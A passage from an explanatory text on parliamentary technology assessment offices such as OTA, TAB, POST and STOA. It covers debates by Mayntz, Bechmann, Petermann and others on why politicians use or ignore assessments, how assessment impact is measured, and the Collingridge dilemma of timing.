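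The percentages look more exact than they are. Staff from the offices helped with the scoring, and the French, British and European Parliament offices filled in their own tables. Equal weighting also hides differences in power. Suppose a parliament is an office's only client and provides all its money, while scientists control the other seven points. Parliament would score only 22 per cent, although it could close the office in its next budget. The model is more useful as a checklist for people designing an office, because using it requires them to decide who will have a say at each stage.

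### Is a ministry a better home than a parliament?

Renate Mayntz doubted in the 1980s that parliament was the best place for assessment. She argued in *Learning processes* that an office serving a parliament can hardly stay out of the conflicts between government and opposition, or between factions within the main parties. Members will use its studies to support party positions, and may prevent a study if they foresee that the results would help a weaker party. Senior civil servants have to think about politics too, but she believed their training made them more interested in whether a measure would work. She concluded, "at least for the time being", that assessment generally had a better chance in countries where ministry officials played a large part in making policy.

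Mayntz argued that an assessment office should be close to the people who write the laws, so the right place for it depended on the country. Ministries drafted most legislation in West Germany, but parliamentary commissions did so in Italy, which suggested that an Italian office should serve the legislature. Placing an office among the ministries would be difficult too, because German ministries guarded their autonomy and would see a separate assessment office as a threat. An office inside the technology ministry might do better, but it would still come into conflict with those responsible for economic policy. Mayntz also warned against copying foreign institutions. Royal commissions mattered in Britain because the country had a tradition of consulting them, and a similar commission elsewhere might be seen as intruding.

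Parliamentary offices have lasted better than one might expect from this argument. The French, British, German, Finnish and European Parliament bodies all began between 1983 and 1993, and all were still EPTA members in 2026. Mayntz's two main examples turned out the opposite of what she expected. Germany, where she thought ministries offered the better chance, has since 1990 had an office that works only for parliament. Italy's parliamentary assessment committee was a full EPTA member in 2012 but is not on the 2026 list.

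The offices that lasted have rules to guard against the danger she described. France allocates seats by party strength and alternates the chair between chambers, while Germany gives each party a place in the group that selects topics. But if every party has to support a topic, any of them can keep an awkward one off the programme, and outsiders may never learn that anyone proposed it. So the survival of these offices does not disprove Mayntz's point about blocked studies, and avoiding some disputes may even have helped them last.

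Denmark's experience gives some support to Mayntz's view. The Danish board wrote in 2012 that a decade of "block politics", a hard division between left and right, had reduced demand for independent assessments. It cited a marked fall in requests for parliamentary hearings. The board had just lost its public status and had reason to blame politics, but its explanation matches the mechanism she had predicted.

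There is much less evidence about ministries. The Swiss programme, which came closest to what she had in mind, left the Home Affairs department's council after 16 years. Austria's institute belongs to the Academy of Sciences. EPTA's table lists about 20 staff and a budget of around €1.5 million, roughly two-thirds of it from the science ministry. Van Est and colleagues nevertheless saw the institute moving closer to parliament, and it has since moved from associate to full membership of EPTA. When the Flemish parliament gave up its institute in 2012, the regional government moved the research to a technology institute. None of these was a unit inside a ministry. Such units could be doing well without appearing in EPTA's lists, because EPTA admits only bodies that serve parliaments.

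Mayntz was also more concerned with whether technology assessment offices influenced policy than with whether they survived. A parliament can keep a small office for decades while ministry officials draft the laws without consulting it. German legislators have requested many studies from TAB, which suggests that they want them, but the requests do not show what they do with the results.

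## Why do politicians set assessments aside?

By the 1980s, many people complained that technology assessment had much less influence than it could have. In *Learning processes*, a 1986 essay republished in English in *Back to the Roots* (Grunwald, Krings and colleagues, 2025), Renate Mayntz argued that politicians neglect assessments mainly because the effectiveness of a measure is low on their list of concerns. Many people blamed the field's weak methods and expected politicians to pay more attention once the studies improved, but she thought this was partly an illusion.

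She criticised the belief, strong in the 1960s and 1970s, that governments could steer society with the help of scientific models. Grunwald and colleagues think the essay is still relevant, partly because digitalisation and enthusiasm for AI have revived the hope of predicting the world from data.

### Two kinds of rationality

Mayntz calls a decision substantively rational if it achieves its aim at a reasonable cost and without side effects that outweigh the benefit. Assessments are meant to improve decisions in this sense. Political rationality, by contrast, is about political survival. Politicians have to keep their allies loyal and have some visible success to point to, so they often first consider how a proposal would affect the balance of power between parties, factions and individual office-holders.

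A measure also has to be feasible, which means that the people who draft it and carry it out must support it or at least tolerate it. Winning their agreement often means knowingly making the measure less effective. Mayntz cites Pierre Massé, the head of France's economic planning commission, who gave up what he considered the best solution because the main players in economic policy could not agree on it. Similarly, a project's funding depends less on its costs and benefits than on how powerful its supporters are and how urgent the problem looks, so it helps if its supporters can call the situation a crisis.

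Suppose a minister wants cleaner lorries. An assessment finds that compulsory filters would remove 100 tonnes of soot a year, while a grant for new engines would remove 40 tonnes and cost more. Hauliers would fight the filters and accept the grant. If the filter law has a one in ten chance of passing and the grant has a nine in ten chance, the minister can expect to remove 10 tonnes a year with filters and 36 with the grant. On these numbers, the grant is both politically safer and better for the air. The two kinds of rationality are therefore less separate than Mayntz's terms suggest, and an assessor who ignores a law's chances of passing leaves out something that affects the result.

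Mayntz attributes this to the pressures politicians work under rather than to bad character. They face regular elections, governments depend on majorities, and a politician without support cannot carry out any policy. She thought politicians would give more weight to substance only if their short-term success depended on showing that their decisions had solved problems. Sometimes a government only wants voters to see that it cares about an issue. It then has little use for a careful account of what the measure would do, and an opinion poll helps it more.

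### Why a sound study can be unwelcome

Mayntz thought that assessors, who usually say they only inform, claim a much larger role than this suggests. She quotes a 1973 definition in which the assessor identifies all of a technology's effects, ranks the alternative solutions by their social costs and benefits, and recommends policy changes. An adviser who did all that would leave the politician very little to decide, and politicians regard deciding as their job. OTA customarily listed options instead of recommending one, which reduced this conflict, but whoever draws up the list still influences the choice.

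Politicians who do not share the values behind a study tend to reject its facts as well, even when the authors have tried to keep the two apart. Mayntz gives an example from her own field, in which two German researchers ranked ways of setting up assessment bodies. They based their top choices on their belief that informing the public was important. Mayntz expected readers who did not share that aim to reject the whole analysis. Those readers would be right to question the ranking, but the descriptions of how each model worked could still be accurate.

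Leaving values out may not help much either. OTA's polygraph study kept to the scientific evidence, but a senior Pentagon official still disagreed with it.

According to Mayntz, the main reason is that politicians use an assessment only as far as it serves their purposes. They therefore tend to use it to justify a decision, or a refusal to decide, when it should have been the basis for deciding. They rarely follow a study that suggests dropping a measure they want. Advisers often make this worse by taking the official aim of a policy at face value. Mayntz compares such advisers to someone who tells a young man that the weather is too poor for swimming, when he is going to the pool to meet a young woman.

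Politicians can then use uncertainty as an excuse. They look for flaws in the method only when they dislike the result. Nearly every assessment has some flaws, and those that go further into social effects have more, because social effects are harder to foresee than technical ones. Mayntz expected politicians to want evidence least when the stakes are high, because people are less willing to take a forecast on trust when they think their jobs or lives depend on it.

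### What German officials said about advice

Mayntz supports her point about justification with a survey of senior German civil servants that Hannes Friedrich published in 1970. She reports that two-thirds of the officials explicitly mentioned that scientific advice had political functions. The function they cited most often was to give scientific backing to decisions that they had already made or were about to make, but she gives no percentage for that answer. Some also valued advice as a source of "objective reasons for rejecting undesirable demands" from organised interests. The two-thirds figure covers officials who mentioned any political function, so it does not show how many used advice to justify decisions, or how many studies were used that way.

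The survey was also about scientific advice in general, and its respondents were officials. If even officials used advice politically, elected politicians probably did so more. But the answers also suggest that officials are less different from politicians than they would have to be to justify her preference for ministries.

An earlier study by Mayntz gives a different picture. *Das Beratungswesen im Bundesministerium für Jugend, Familie und Gesundheit* examined 25 advisory bodies connected with West Germany's ministry for youth, family and health in 1974 and 1975. Her team read the files, interviewed the officials in charge and received questionnaires from 319 advisers, a response rate of 73 per cent. When advisers and officials rated the importance of ten possible functions, both groups put the informational ones first (pointing out neglected problems, collecting data and proposing solutions).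 They rated political functions clearly lower, except for representing the people a policy affected. The team also found that political motives dominated the ministry's reasons for setting up a body only in exceptional cases, such as a commission on doctors' fees.

These ratings probably make the advice look better than it was. Mayntz warned that some respondents had described what their advisory body ought to do instead of what it did. The list also had no item for justifying a decision already made. The closest item was defending the ministry's plans in public, which officials rated higher than the advisers did. Together, the two studies show that the people involved were familiar with political use, but not that it was the main use.

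The ministry study also found that officials had to support the committees and work through their output, which usually limited the use of advice far more than the committees' budgets did. Some bodies with broad remits also gave advice on matters that the ministry could not settle alone, and this advice often had no effect.

### Bechmann's three barriers

Gotthard Bechmann built on Mayntz's account in 1992, but gave more weight to difficulties that would exist even if every politician were well disposed towards assessments. Scientists work slowly, try to cover a subject fully and often end with a hypothesis, while politicians have to settle one particular case, usually in a hurry. More information can also leave politicians less certain what to do. Bechmann described three barriers to using an assessment: scientific, organisational and political.

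The scientific barrier comes from the difficulty of the subject. An assessment needs several disciplines, some of which reveal much more about the technology than others. It deals with systems that nobody can predict in detail. It also has to stop tracing effects somewhere, and a critic can always ask why it did not go one step further. A study of working from home, for example, might follow the effects from office rents to commuting, then to shops in the suburbs and perhaps to family life.

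Bechmann therefore wanted assessors to disclose their value judgments, their assumptions and where they had cut the analysis short. This is good practice because it lets readers check the work, but if Mayntz is right, it also shows hostile readers where to attack.

The same problem can help politicians who would rather not decide, because they can always ask for further consequences to be studied. Bechmann feared that assessments might end up preventing only decisions with demonstrably scandalous effects, and would give little guidance on fundamental alternatives.

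The organisational barrier exists because nobody controls technological development centrally. Companies, laboratories and users make their own choices, and each group sees different advantages and drawbacks. Assessors have to write for all of them, which makes it hard to be both useful and independent. A clear recommendation makes a decision easier, but the more specific it is, the more likely the assessor is to take a side and endanger the scientific independence that makes the advice valuable.

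Bechmann used the term "barrier of power" to make much the same point as Mayntz. People assume that assessors have some political influence, whether or not the assessors want it, which puts them in competition with the politicians they advise. Assessors need to be close enough to affect decisions without letting politicians take over the work for short-term ends.

The remedy depends on the barrier. More research may help when there is a gap in the science, and talking to more of the groups involved may help when decision-making is scattered. Neither will help much when a minister understood the report and did not like it.

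### Can the argument explain why some studies get used?

Mayntz's account fits the reception of the polygraph study well. Jack Brooks's committee already doubted polygraphs and used OTA's findings, while the Pentagon wanted the tests and rejected the findings. One could have predicted both reactions before anyone read the report. Frank Horton, the committee's senior Republican, is harder to explain, because he did not join his party colleagues' dissent. But he had supported the request for the study, and he may have put loyalty to the committee above loyalty to his party.

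The claim that politicians use or ignore studies for political gain predicts nothing if the motive is identified afterwards, because one can be found for almost any decision. To test the claim, researchers would have to record, before a study appeared, what each politician stood to gain. Politicians who gave up a declared position after reading an assessment, even though this hurt their own interests, would be evidence against it.

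Her remark about short-term success suggests that politicians should be more likely to accept an assessment when a failure would become obvious before the next election, or when the parties have not yet committed themselves. For example, a warning that a new tax computer will break down in the spring should get more attention than a warning about soil quality in thirty years.

Every democracy has elections and parties, so differences between assessment offices need further explanation. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez (2003), in *Shaping the impact*, look for it in the rules and incentives of each political system. They compared European parliamentary offices through questionnaires and interviews with the people in charge. In their view, parliaments want information both to help them decide and to make their decisions look legitimate, so justification is part of the demand for assessment and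 not simply a misuse of it.

An office's success then depends on how much support it can win inside and outside parliament, and on whether it can reach decision-makers who have limited attention and whom many others are trying to advise. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez argue that in the US Congress, for example, where committees and subcommittees held much of the power, an internal office could influence decisions without strong ties outside Congress. This goes further than Mayntz's general argument, although she too thought that an office's place in the political system affected its influence. The evidence is weak because it relies on the heads of these offices, who were hardly neutral judges of their own impact.

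### Poor studies, and the case for trial and error

Mayntz also wrote that the methods had to improve, and that without reliable information even the most willing politician could not weigh the alternatives carefully. Assessors could use her argument to blame politics whenever nobody acts on their work, but she did not intend that. OTA's internal review of 1993 supports her, because the congressional staff who had no use for unanalysed policy options were not objecting on political grounds.

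Low standards also make political misuse easier. In *Die wissenschaftliche Agrarpolitik in der agrarpolitischen Willensbildung*, the agricultural economists Schmitt and Timmermann (1971) assumed, as Mayntz later did, that politicians favour the theories that suit their interests. They concluded that a discipline which lets unsound theories compete with sound ones can legitimise any kind of policy. They thought the damage was worst when advisers claimed to be neutral but were not. A good study makes it harder for a minister to claim that science supports the opposite, though it cannot force the minister to act on it.

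Mayntz also conceded that acting without systematic knowledge can sometimes be rational. The less people know about what will determine a policy's results, the riskier a prediction is, and the stronger the case for a government to try something, watch what happens and correct it. She took this approach from Charles Lindblom, the American political scientist known for the theory of incrementalism, or policymaking by small steps.

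Given this concession, not every rejected assessment should count as a failure. A minister who sets aside a shaky forecast and starts a small trial may have better reasons than one who follows the forecast. The assessor can still help by working out what to measure during the trial and which mistakes would be hard to undo.

But Mayntz added the condition that the programme be designed from the outset to allow later changes. Trial and error depends on evaluating the programme, and politicians who need a visible success have as much reason to avoid a bad evaluation as a bad forecast. Mayntz's source for the habit of attacking the methods behind unwelcome results was Hans-Ulrich Derlien's 1976 study of how the state evaluates its own programmes. A government that says it will learn as it goes may therefore run into the same resistance after it has spent the money.

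### Influence that takes years

Thomas Petermann thought people were too quick to call assessment a failure. In a 1999 article, he objected to the idea that advice succeeds only if politicians promptly adopt all of it. According to Petermann, decades of research on how people use science had found that politicians take a report apart, keep some of the pieces and combine them with what they know from elsewhere. A finding may appear years later, reworded, in a law, a funding programme or a speech. People who never commissioned the report may also use it, perhaps because they heard about it in the news.

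Over time, advice may change what decision-makers assume about a problem. Petermann calls this policy learning, a term he takes from the political scientist Paul Sabatier. On this view, a legislator who votes against a report's conclusion may still learn something from it that affects a later vote.

Petermann also rejected the assumption that scientists reason better than politicians. Experts disagree about the facts of complicated problems and about what society's goals should be, so he saw nothing inherently wrong in politicians using assessments selectively. That seems right as long as they do not reverse a report's finding. An official who cited OTA's finding on polygraphs in criminal investigations to support screening employees with them would be misusing the report.

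Assessors also compete with many other advisers. In 1984, West Germany's federal government had 528 advisory committees with 7,000 members. And often no single politician can carry out what a report suggests. Petermann points out that the German state left much technical standard-setting to industry associations and negotiated research programmes with scientific organisations. Even if the Bundestag's research committee agreed with an entire TAB report, it might control only a few of the decisions the report dealt with.

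Petermann is right that slow and indirect effects still count as effects. But they are even harder to disprove than Mayntz's political motives, because a report that seems to have changed nothing may still have changed someone's thinking. For example, the 1988 law on private employers' polygraph tests looks like the kind of delayed and displaced influence that Petermann describes, in this case from the polygraph study. But members of Congress could also have turned against polygraphs for other reasons.

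Telling the two apart would require more specific evidence, such as an argument that appeared first in the report and later in members' speeches, or members' own accounts of what changed their minds. Assessors have a practical reason to look for this evidence, because when parliament next sets their office's budget, it will not credit the office for influence that nobody remembers.

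## How often do assessments change decisions?

There is no reliable figure for how often assessments change decisions. People who worked in assessment offices say that a report occasionally leads directly to a decision. Researchers who interviewed congressional staff found that they knew and used a good deal of analysis, mostly for political ends. The answer also depends on what counts as a change. Nearly every assessment succeeds if a legislator only has to learn something, but there are only a few candidates if a law has to differ from what parliament would have passed without the report, and the evidence for those is incomplete.

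### What counts as use

Researchers commonly distinguish three kinds of use. Suppose a parliament receives a report on voting machines. The use is instrumental if a committee requires paper records because the report showed that the count could not be checked without them. It is conceptual if the report leads a member who saw the machines as a way to save money to worry about whether losers will trust the result. It is symbolic if someone who already opposed the machines quotes the report in a speech. One person can use the same report in all three ways, but an outsider will usually see only the speech.

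Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who studied how governments use research, looked for these differences in Congress. In *Congressional committees as users of analysis*, Weiss (1989) reports from interviews that committee staff knew of much analysis and used it mainly for political advantage, which is close to what Mayntz had predicted. But the staff also took analysis seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular issues, which fits Mayntz's argument less well. They valued information more when they knew and trusted the source and understood the source's political motives.

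Weiss saw little sign of "enlightenment", her term for staff using analysis to rethink a problem. She suggested that this might happen elsewhere and reach Congress through informal channels. Interviews are also poor at detecting it, because people will probably remember putting a finding into a speech last month but may not know which document started a five-year shift in their view of nuclear waste.

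European assessors have come to nearly the opposite conclusion. In TAMI, a two-year project funded by the European Commission, a dozen organisations, most of them assessment bodies, discussed what impact they could realistically expect. The Europäische Akademie (2004), a German research institute, published the results. According to the TAMI group, the few existing studies, based partly on interviews with assessors and their clients, showed that assessments could be expected to have conceptual but not instrumental uses. Policymakers might notice that a problem affected other fields, for example, or change their priorities, but they did not treat a report as a guideline for action.

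The difference may come partly from the researchers asking different people. Committee staff work on particular bills and need arguments for them. Assessors see more of the discussion around a study, but they have an interest in believing that their influence is deep but hard to see.

GAO, Congress's auditor, proposed a much lower standard in *Use of Policy Information and Analysis in the Congress* (1981). It counted analysis as used if decision-makers were aware of it when they made the decision. By this test, the Pentagon used OTA's polygraph study, because General Stilwell knew it well enough to disagree with it. The test is easy to apply, but it cannot show whether a report made any difference.

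### How Congress used OTA's work

The most detailed evidence on OTA comes from the political scientist David Whiteman. During the 99th Congress (1985–1986), he studied how 92 congressional "enterprises" (legislators and their staff) searched for information on four issues. *Congress and Policy Analysis* (Whiteman 1997) draws on 318 interviews, two questionnaires and his own observation. He found more awareness and use of policy analysis than most earlier researchers had. Congress's support agencies were important sources for staff, and on the issues OTA had studied, its work had "a very significant place" in their information networks.

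Whiteman's design had the advantage of starting with people who needed information and asking where they found it. A researcher who starts with a report and looks for its readers will usually find some, and can easily overestimate how much the report mattered to them compared with their other sources of information. But the result gives no evidence about issues OTA had not studied, and four issues are too few to represent everything Congress dealt with in those two years.

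An assessment can be an important source for legislators without changing their decision. Patashnik and Peck's *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis?* (2014) cites Whiteman's 1995 book among the empirical studies that found analysis had "little independent impact" on what legislators did. This is compatible with Whiteman's finding of widespread use, because a committee's staff can read an OTA report closely, take their best arguments from it, and still draft the bill their chairman had wanted all along. Jack Brooks's use of the polygraph study looked much like this.

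In *The paradox of policy analysis*, Shulock (1999) asked why a society would invest so heavily in analysis that apparently does not lead to better decisions. One answer is that analysis has other legitimate uses. It gives politicians a language for debating an issue, helps them justify action they had no chance to plan carefully, and shows the public that they followed a proper process. Shulock predicted how committees would use analysis if they wanted it to solve problems, and how they would use it for these other purposes. Data on congressional committees from 1985 to 1994 supported the second set of predictions. The study tested general patterns, so some individual reports may still have solved problems.

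Patashnik and Peck find this view too cynical. They point to the "massive investment" Congress has made in its own analysts over half a century. They also argue that members have a selfish reason to want accurate forecasts, because a law with unexpected effects can embarrass those who voted for it. Weiss's interviews support this argument, since staff did treat analysis as a warning. Patashnik and Peck also object that critics judge Congress by an apolitical standard that executive agencies do not meet either. Analysis can help define a problem, compare alternatives or check on a programme years later, and a researcher who looks only at the final vote will miss these uses.

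Their argument from spending is weaker, because politicians may pay for reports without much intention of using them. Lewallen (2023), in *Expertise for emerging technology*, examined every report OTA published from 1974 to 1995. Almost every committee requested at least one, but most requests came from a few committees in each chamber, and these tended to have less prestige among members. Lewallen argues that receiving a report has a social value of its own, because it signals that a politician is important enough to be kept informed. The requests raised the profile of committee leaders on science and technology but were not directly related to immediate legislative efforts.

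A report that is not tied to a pending bill can hardly change one soon. But Congress set up OTA to give early indications, so one would expect its reports to come before the bills. A chairman might send OTA the same letter whether he wanted attention or was thinking ten years ahead. The link with low prestige favours Lewallen's explanation, though committees that deal with technical subjects may be both less sought after and more in need of technical advice.

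The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and its staff made fairly modest claims about the influence of its reports. Vary Coates, who had worked there, wrote in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* that a report "occasionally" had a clear, identifiable impact on a congressional decision or a federal programme. OTA's internal review of 1993 credited its reports with helping to frame debates "in many instances", but the reviewers were studying the quality of the reports and did not trace what happened to any bill. Four former congressional staff members evaluated 12 reports for the review and thought that a third were so badly organised that they were extremely difficult to use.

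### The TAMI grid

The TAMI group wanted a way to describe effects that fall short of a new law. It defined impact as "any change with regard to the state of knowledge, opinions held and actions taken" by people involved in a debate on technology. It combined these three kinds of effect with three aspects of an issue: the technology, the social conflict around it, and the policy choices. This produced a grid of nine cells, which contain 21 possible roles for an assessment. The table shortens the group's descriptions.

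| | Knowledge | Opinions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | People can see the technical options and their consequences | The issue gets onto the political agenda or into public debate, or people consider new scenarios | Someone starts a new plan or inquiry, or policy takes a new direction |
| **Social** | People understand who disagrees and why | Opponents reconsider their positions, end a deadlock or begin to cooperate | Government adopts new ways of making decisions, or widens public debate |
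| **Policy** | People know what policy could aim for and how existing policies perform | Debate makes policies more comprehensive, tests them, or makes them seem more legitimate | Politicians narrow the options, put an innovation into practice or pass a law |

For example, Armin Grunwald, who heads TAB, writes in *Science Advice to Parliaments* (2026) that TAB's report on nanotechnology led the Bundestag in 2003 to call on the federal government to promote research into the possible health risks of very small particles (nanotoxicology). The research committee, which had received the report as TAB's client, initiated the request. It belongs in the technical row under actions, because parliament asked for further investigation of the problem. The study presumably also had effects in the other two columns, since members must have learned about the risks and come to think that research on them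 deserved funding.

This is a good case for instrumental use because the decision was specific and the committee that received the report also proposed the action. The decision was limited, though, since the Bundestag asked the government to support research and did not restrict any product. To be confident that the report caused it, one would need to know whether the committee had already been considering such research, and whether scientists or other governments were urging it.

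The grid helps people be clear about what they are claiming. If an office says a project "had impact", others can ask which cell it means. The TAMI group thought effects on knowledge were more likely than effects on the political agenda or on legislation, but smaller. It also warned against reading the columns as a sequence in time, because people can change their minds while still discussing the study's questions with the assessors.

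However, the definition is too broad to use for counting. If one legislator learns one fact from a report, the state of knowledge has changed, so almost any study that someone reads has had an impact. The same 100 reports might score close to 100 per cent in the knowledge column and a few per cent in the bottom right-hand cell. The group did not present the grid as a way to measure impact, and said it was not trying to produce detailed criteria for evaluation.

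### The evidence from European offices

TAB has written more than 200 reports since 1990. Grunwald says the Bundestag "occasionally" uses them directly for decisions, but most have a more indirect effect on opinion. Besides nanotechnology, his examples of direct consequences include a report on a long power cut across much of Germany. The report found that many people would probably die after only a few days. Grunwald says it led to a critical review of the civil protection services concerned and to measures to protect the public better.

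His other example is a study of the switch between winter and summer time. German Christian Democrats passed it to the European Parliament through their party group there, and Grunwald writes that it led the Parliament in 2019 to abolish summer time, subject to agreement among the member states. The study's influence is less certain here. In 2018 the European Commission had already proposed ending the clock changes, so the Parliament would have had a proposal to consider even if no one had read the German study. The example does show that a report can reach politicians well beyond the committee that ordered it.

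Three examples among more than 200 reports is less than 1.5 per cent, but Grunwald was illustrating his point and did not set out to list every case, so this is not an estimate of how often TAB changes decisions. Even if there were ten times as many examples, only about one report in seven would have been used directly, which fits his word "occasionally" and what Coates wrote about OTA. Grunwald and Coates know their offices well and had every reason to mention successes, so their modest claims deserve some weight.

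Case studies can show more of how a report reached politicians. *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012), from another European project, PACITA, describes eight countries and regions, with one assessment project from each. The subjects included genetically modified crops in Catalonia, future energy systems in Denmark, digital inclusion in Flanders, online gambling in Norway and anti-ageing medicine in Switzerland. The German account follows the power-cut study from the original request, through a preliminary study and a discussion of the draft with members of parliament, to a public committee meeting.

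These accounts rest on interviews, archives, websites, earlier descriptions and expert judgement. They were meant to illustrate daily practice, and because they cover one project per office, they cannot show how often projects succeed. Most of the offices whose work PACITA described were also partners in it. The cases can help readers learn how to get a report discussed in parliament, but they do not show how many other reports went through similar steps and changed nothing.

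The Dutch case concerned the global trade in human body materials. In its entry in EPTA's comparison of offices, the Rathenau Institute reports that national media covered the project, late-night talk shows discussed it repeatedly, and parliament organised a round table. It also reports that a documentary made for the project, "Baby for Sale", led the cabinet to adopt an official position. When the institute wrote this, government bodies were working on the legal questions the study had raised, with the institute's researchers helping as experts. The project therefore belongs in both the opinion and action columns of the TAMI grid. Television seems to have contributed as much to these results as the written report, which may be why a body that also serves the public could achieve them more easily than one that writes mainly for a committee.

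Norway's office had a success that a study of parliament would miss. In 2007 it produced "You decide!", teaching material on privacy and the internet. Organisations in 16 countries adapted it, and the office says nearly a million pupils have used it.

### Satisfied readers and newspaper stories

Most of what the offices report is weaker evidence than this. The Europäische Akademie's book distinguishes impact from success and resonance, which people often confuse with it. An office can have plenty of both without changing a decision. Success depends on what the observer hoped for and may mean only that the client was pleased or that the office survived. Resonance is any visible reaction, from a mention in a newspaper to a new law.

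When Britain's POST surveyed 50 parliamentarians in 2009, over 80 per cent had used its short briefings, called POSTnotes, more than once in the past year. About 220 members of the House of Commons, roughly a third, had signed up to receive every one. POST also tells EPTA that the Commons science committee used its note on rare earth metals in an inquiry into critical minerals, and that members often hold POSTnotes in the debating chamber. This suggests that many politicians find the briefings useful, but it does not show what they did differently after reading them. The survey sample was also small, and the 80 per cent figure could be too high if people who already liked POST were more willing to take part.

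In early 2014 STOA, the European Parliament's technology assessment office, surveyed the 15 members on its governing panel and a sample of the Parliament's staff. The members strongly agreed that they needed impartial scientific information and considered STOA a credible source, but they wanted it better promoted among colleagues who were not on the panel. Those colleagues made up about 98 per cent of the Parliament, and surveying them would have shown more about how widely members used the studies. STOA says that finding an objective way to assess its direct effect on decisions remains a goal.

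TAB uses demand for its studies as one of its indicators, since the Bundestag asks for far more than TAB can produce. Grunwald writes that in recent rounds, committees and party groups have usually made 40 to 50 requests for about 12 places. TAB also reports that a growing range of committees request its studies and discuss the results. This demand shows that politicians accept TAB in the sense of wanting its work, but if Lewallen is right about OTA, some of them may want a report mainly because having one makes them look serious about an issue.

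Austria's institute is the most candid about its influence on politics. In its EPTA entry, it says that a direct link between a project and a decision can sometimes be established but usually cannot, and that it does not always follow up its results as systematically or actively as it could. It measures its success chiefly by academic publications, talks and research grants, which matter to the academy it belongs to. It therefore probably learns more about its standing among researchers than about whether ministers use its work.

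### Why it is hard to give a report the credit

It is hard to tell how often assessments change decisions, partly because, as both TAB and STOA point out, laws rarely name the studies that inspired them. A researcher can search speeches and committee papers for a report's title, but this will find the politicians who wanted to be seen using the report and miss the officials who copied an idea without citing it. It will also miss plans that never became law. If a minister drops a bad scheme because of a report before announcing it, there may be no record of the report's influence.

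Reports also compete with many other sources of advice, as Petermann pointed out. According to the Europäische Akademie, an assessment seldom contains an entirely new idea, because its purpose is to bring together what different experts and groups already know. Even similar wording is therefore weaker evidence that a report influenced a law. If a clause in a law resembles a paragraph in a TAB report, both may come from the same outside expert, who wrote a paper for TAB and later advised the ministry.

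The timing of an assessment's effects makes them hard to measure. Conceptual use can take years, and by then the politicians who read the report may have left. Some effects also come before publication, when assessors, clients and interest groups argue over how to define the problem. A researcher who interviews members on the day a report appears, and again a year later, would record no change in someone who was already convinced during those early meetings.

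The people who can best trace these effects usually work for the assessment offices. They know whom they briefed and which minister called afterwards. But they have a conflict of interest because they need parliament to renew their funding, and they are more likely to remember a report that led to a law than one that nobody mentioned again. Outside researchers such as Whiteman don't have this conflict, but they have to rely on what busy staff can recall.

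A better test would follow every report an office published over several years, including the forgotten ones, and compare them with similar issues that it did not study. TAB's selection process provides such a comparison. About every 18 months, the Bundestag has some 30 proposed topics left over, each of which a committee or party group considered worth studying. Researchers could check whether parliament later acted more often, or differently, on the topics that TAB examined. The two groups would differ somewhat, because a topic needs support from every party to be chosen, and parliament may find it easier to act on such topics anyway. Drawing lots for the last few places would address this problem, if the parties agreed to it.

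## Can an assessment arrive in time?

Legislators facing a vote can often get an assessment in time if they accept a short one. It is much harder to assess a technology early enough to steer it, when nobody yet knows what it will do. Working faster helps assessors meet the deadline for a vote, but it can leave them with even less evidence about the technology's effects.

### Reports that missed the vote

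Supporters and opponents of OTA probably criticised it most often for being slow, according to an account quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports too often came "well after the decisions had been made". He granted that late reports might have some intellectual value, but said they did not help Congress do its job. At a Georgetown Law workshop in 2018, several participants said a report could take 18 months or more because the studies were broad and the peer review was rigorous.

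A Congress lasts two years, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. If a committee requested an 18-month study more than six months into a Congress, the report would come out during the next one, when the committee might have a new chairman with other priorities.

OTA's supporters replied that committees did not have to wait for the final report. The office also gave them testimony, briefings, workshops, working papers and informal advice. In the polygraph case, OTA's director testified before the memorandum came out, and Jack Brooks had already won an amendment that delayed the Pentagon's new rules. Most committees cannot count on postponing a decision in this way.

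Rush Holt, a physicist and member of Congress, defended the reports as timely in 2006 and pointed out that many were still useful more than a decade after the office closed. This does not really answer Walker, because a report can miss the vote it was for and still be useful ten years later. But Congress returns to many subjects, so a report that is late for one bill may be ready in time for another. Lewallen's finding that requests were not directly related to immediate legislative efforts also suggests that many reports were not written for a particular vote.

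Walker was a prominent critic of OTA, and complaints like his do not show how many reports were late. Critics also disagreed about what the office should do. In its early years some complained that it produced too many short analyses, and others later said it focused on long-range studies and neglected what committees needed.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, described a different timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can still control a technology, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

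For example, a town council in 1900 could easily have kept cars out of the centre, but it had no strong reason to. By 1970 it knew about the accidents and the fumes, but thousands of residents had bought houses they could reach only by car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on the UCLA Law Review's website, adds that groups form around a technology, have an interest in keeping it, and obstruct efforts to control it. In the town, these would include garages, road builders and commuters.

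*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a Technology Liberation Front blog post, treats the Collingridge dilemma as in a sense a restatement of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. But faster lawmaking would solve only part of the dilemma, because even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would not know, in a technology's early years, what the law should forbid.

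Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with Collingridge's arguments about how to deal with it. He wanted decision-makers to favour technologies that they could correct after a mistake, and to keep several options open so that they did not depend on any one. An electricity system with many small power stations, for example, is easier to change than one with a few huge plants and specialised infrastructure.

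This gives assessors an easier job than predicting every effect. They can ask which commitments would be expensive to undo, and experience with similar technologies may help them answer. Mayntz similarly thought that governments could learn by trial and error only if they designed programmes to allow later changes. But keeping spare options open costs money, and small plants may be less efficient, so politicians still have to decide how much flexibility to pay for.

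### Why early warnings get little credit

Some warnings come early enough, but Gotthard Bechmann described a paradox about them in a 1994 essay, which Krings, Grunwald and colleagues include in *Back to the Roots*. If politicians heed a warning and nothing bad happens, nobody can tell afterwards whether the harm would have occurred otherwise. If they ignore it and the harm occurs, the warning was useless because it prevented nothing.

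The benefit of TAB's report on a long power cut may be hard to show. If better civil protection saves lives in a future blackout, people may be able to see the benefit. But if a warning led a government to strengthen the grid and no blackout followed, critics could say the money was wasted. An assessment office therefore has little to show for some of its best work when parliament sets its budget. Comparisons between countries can help a little, but only when the countries make different choices. For example, if one country bans a chemical after a warning and its neighbour does not, researchers can compare what happens in each.

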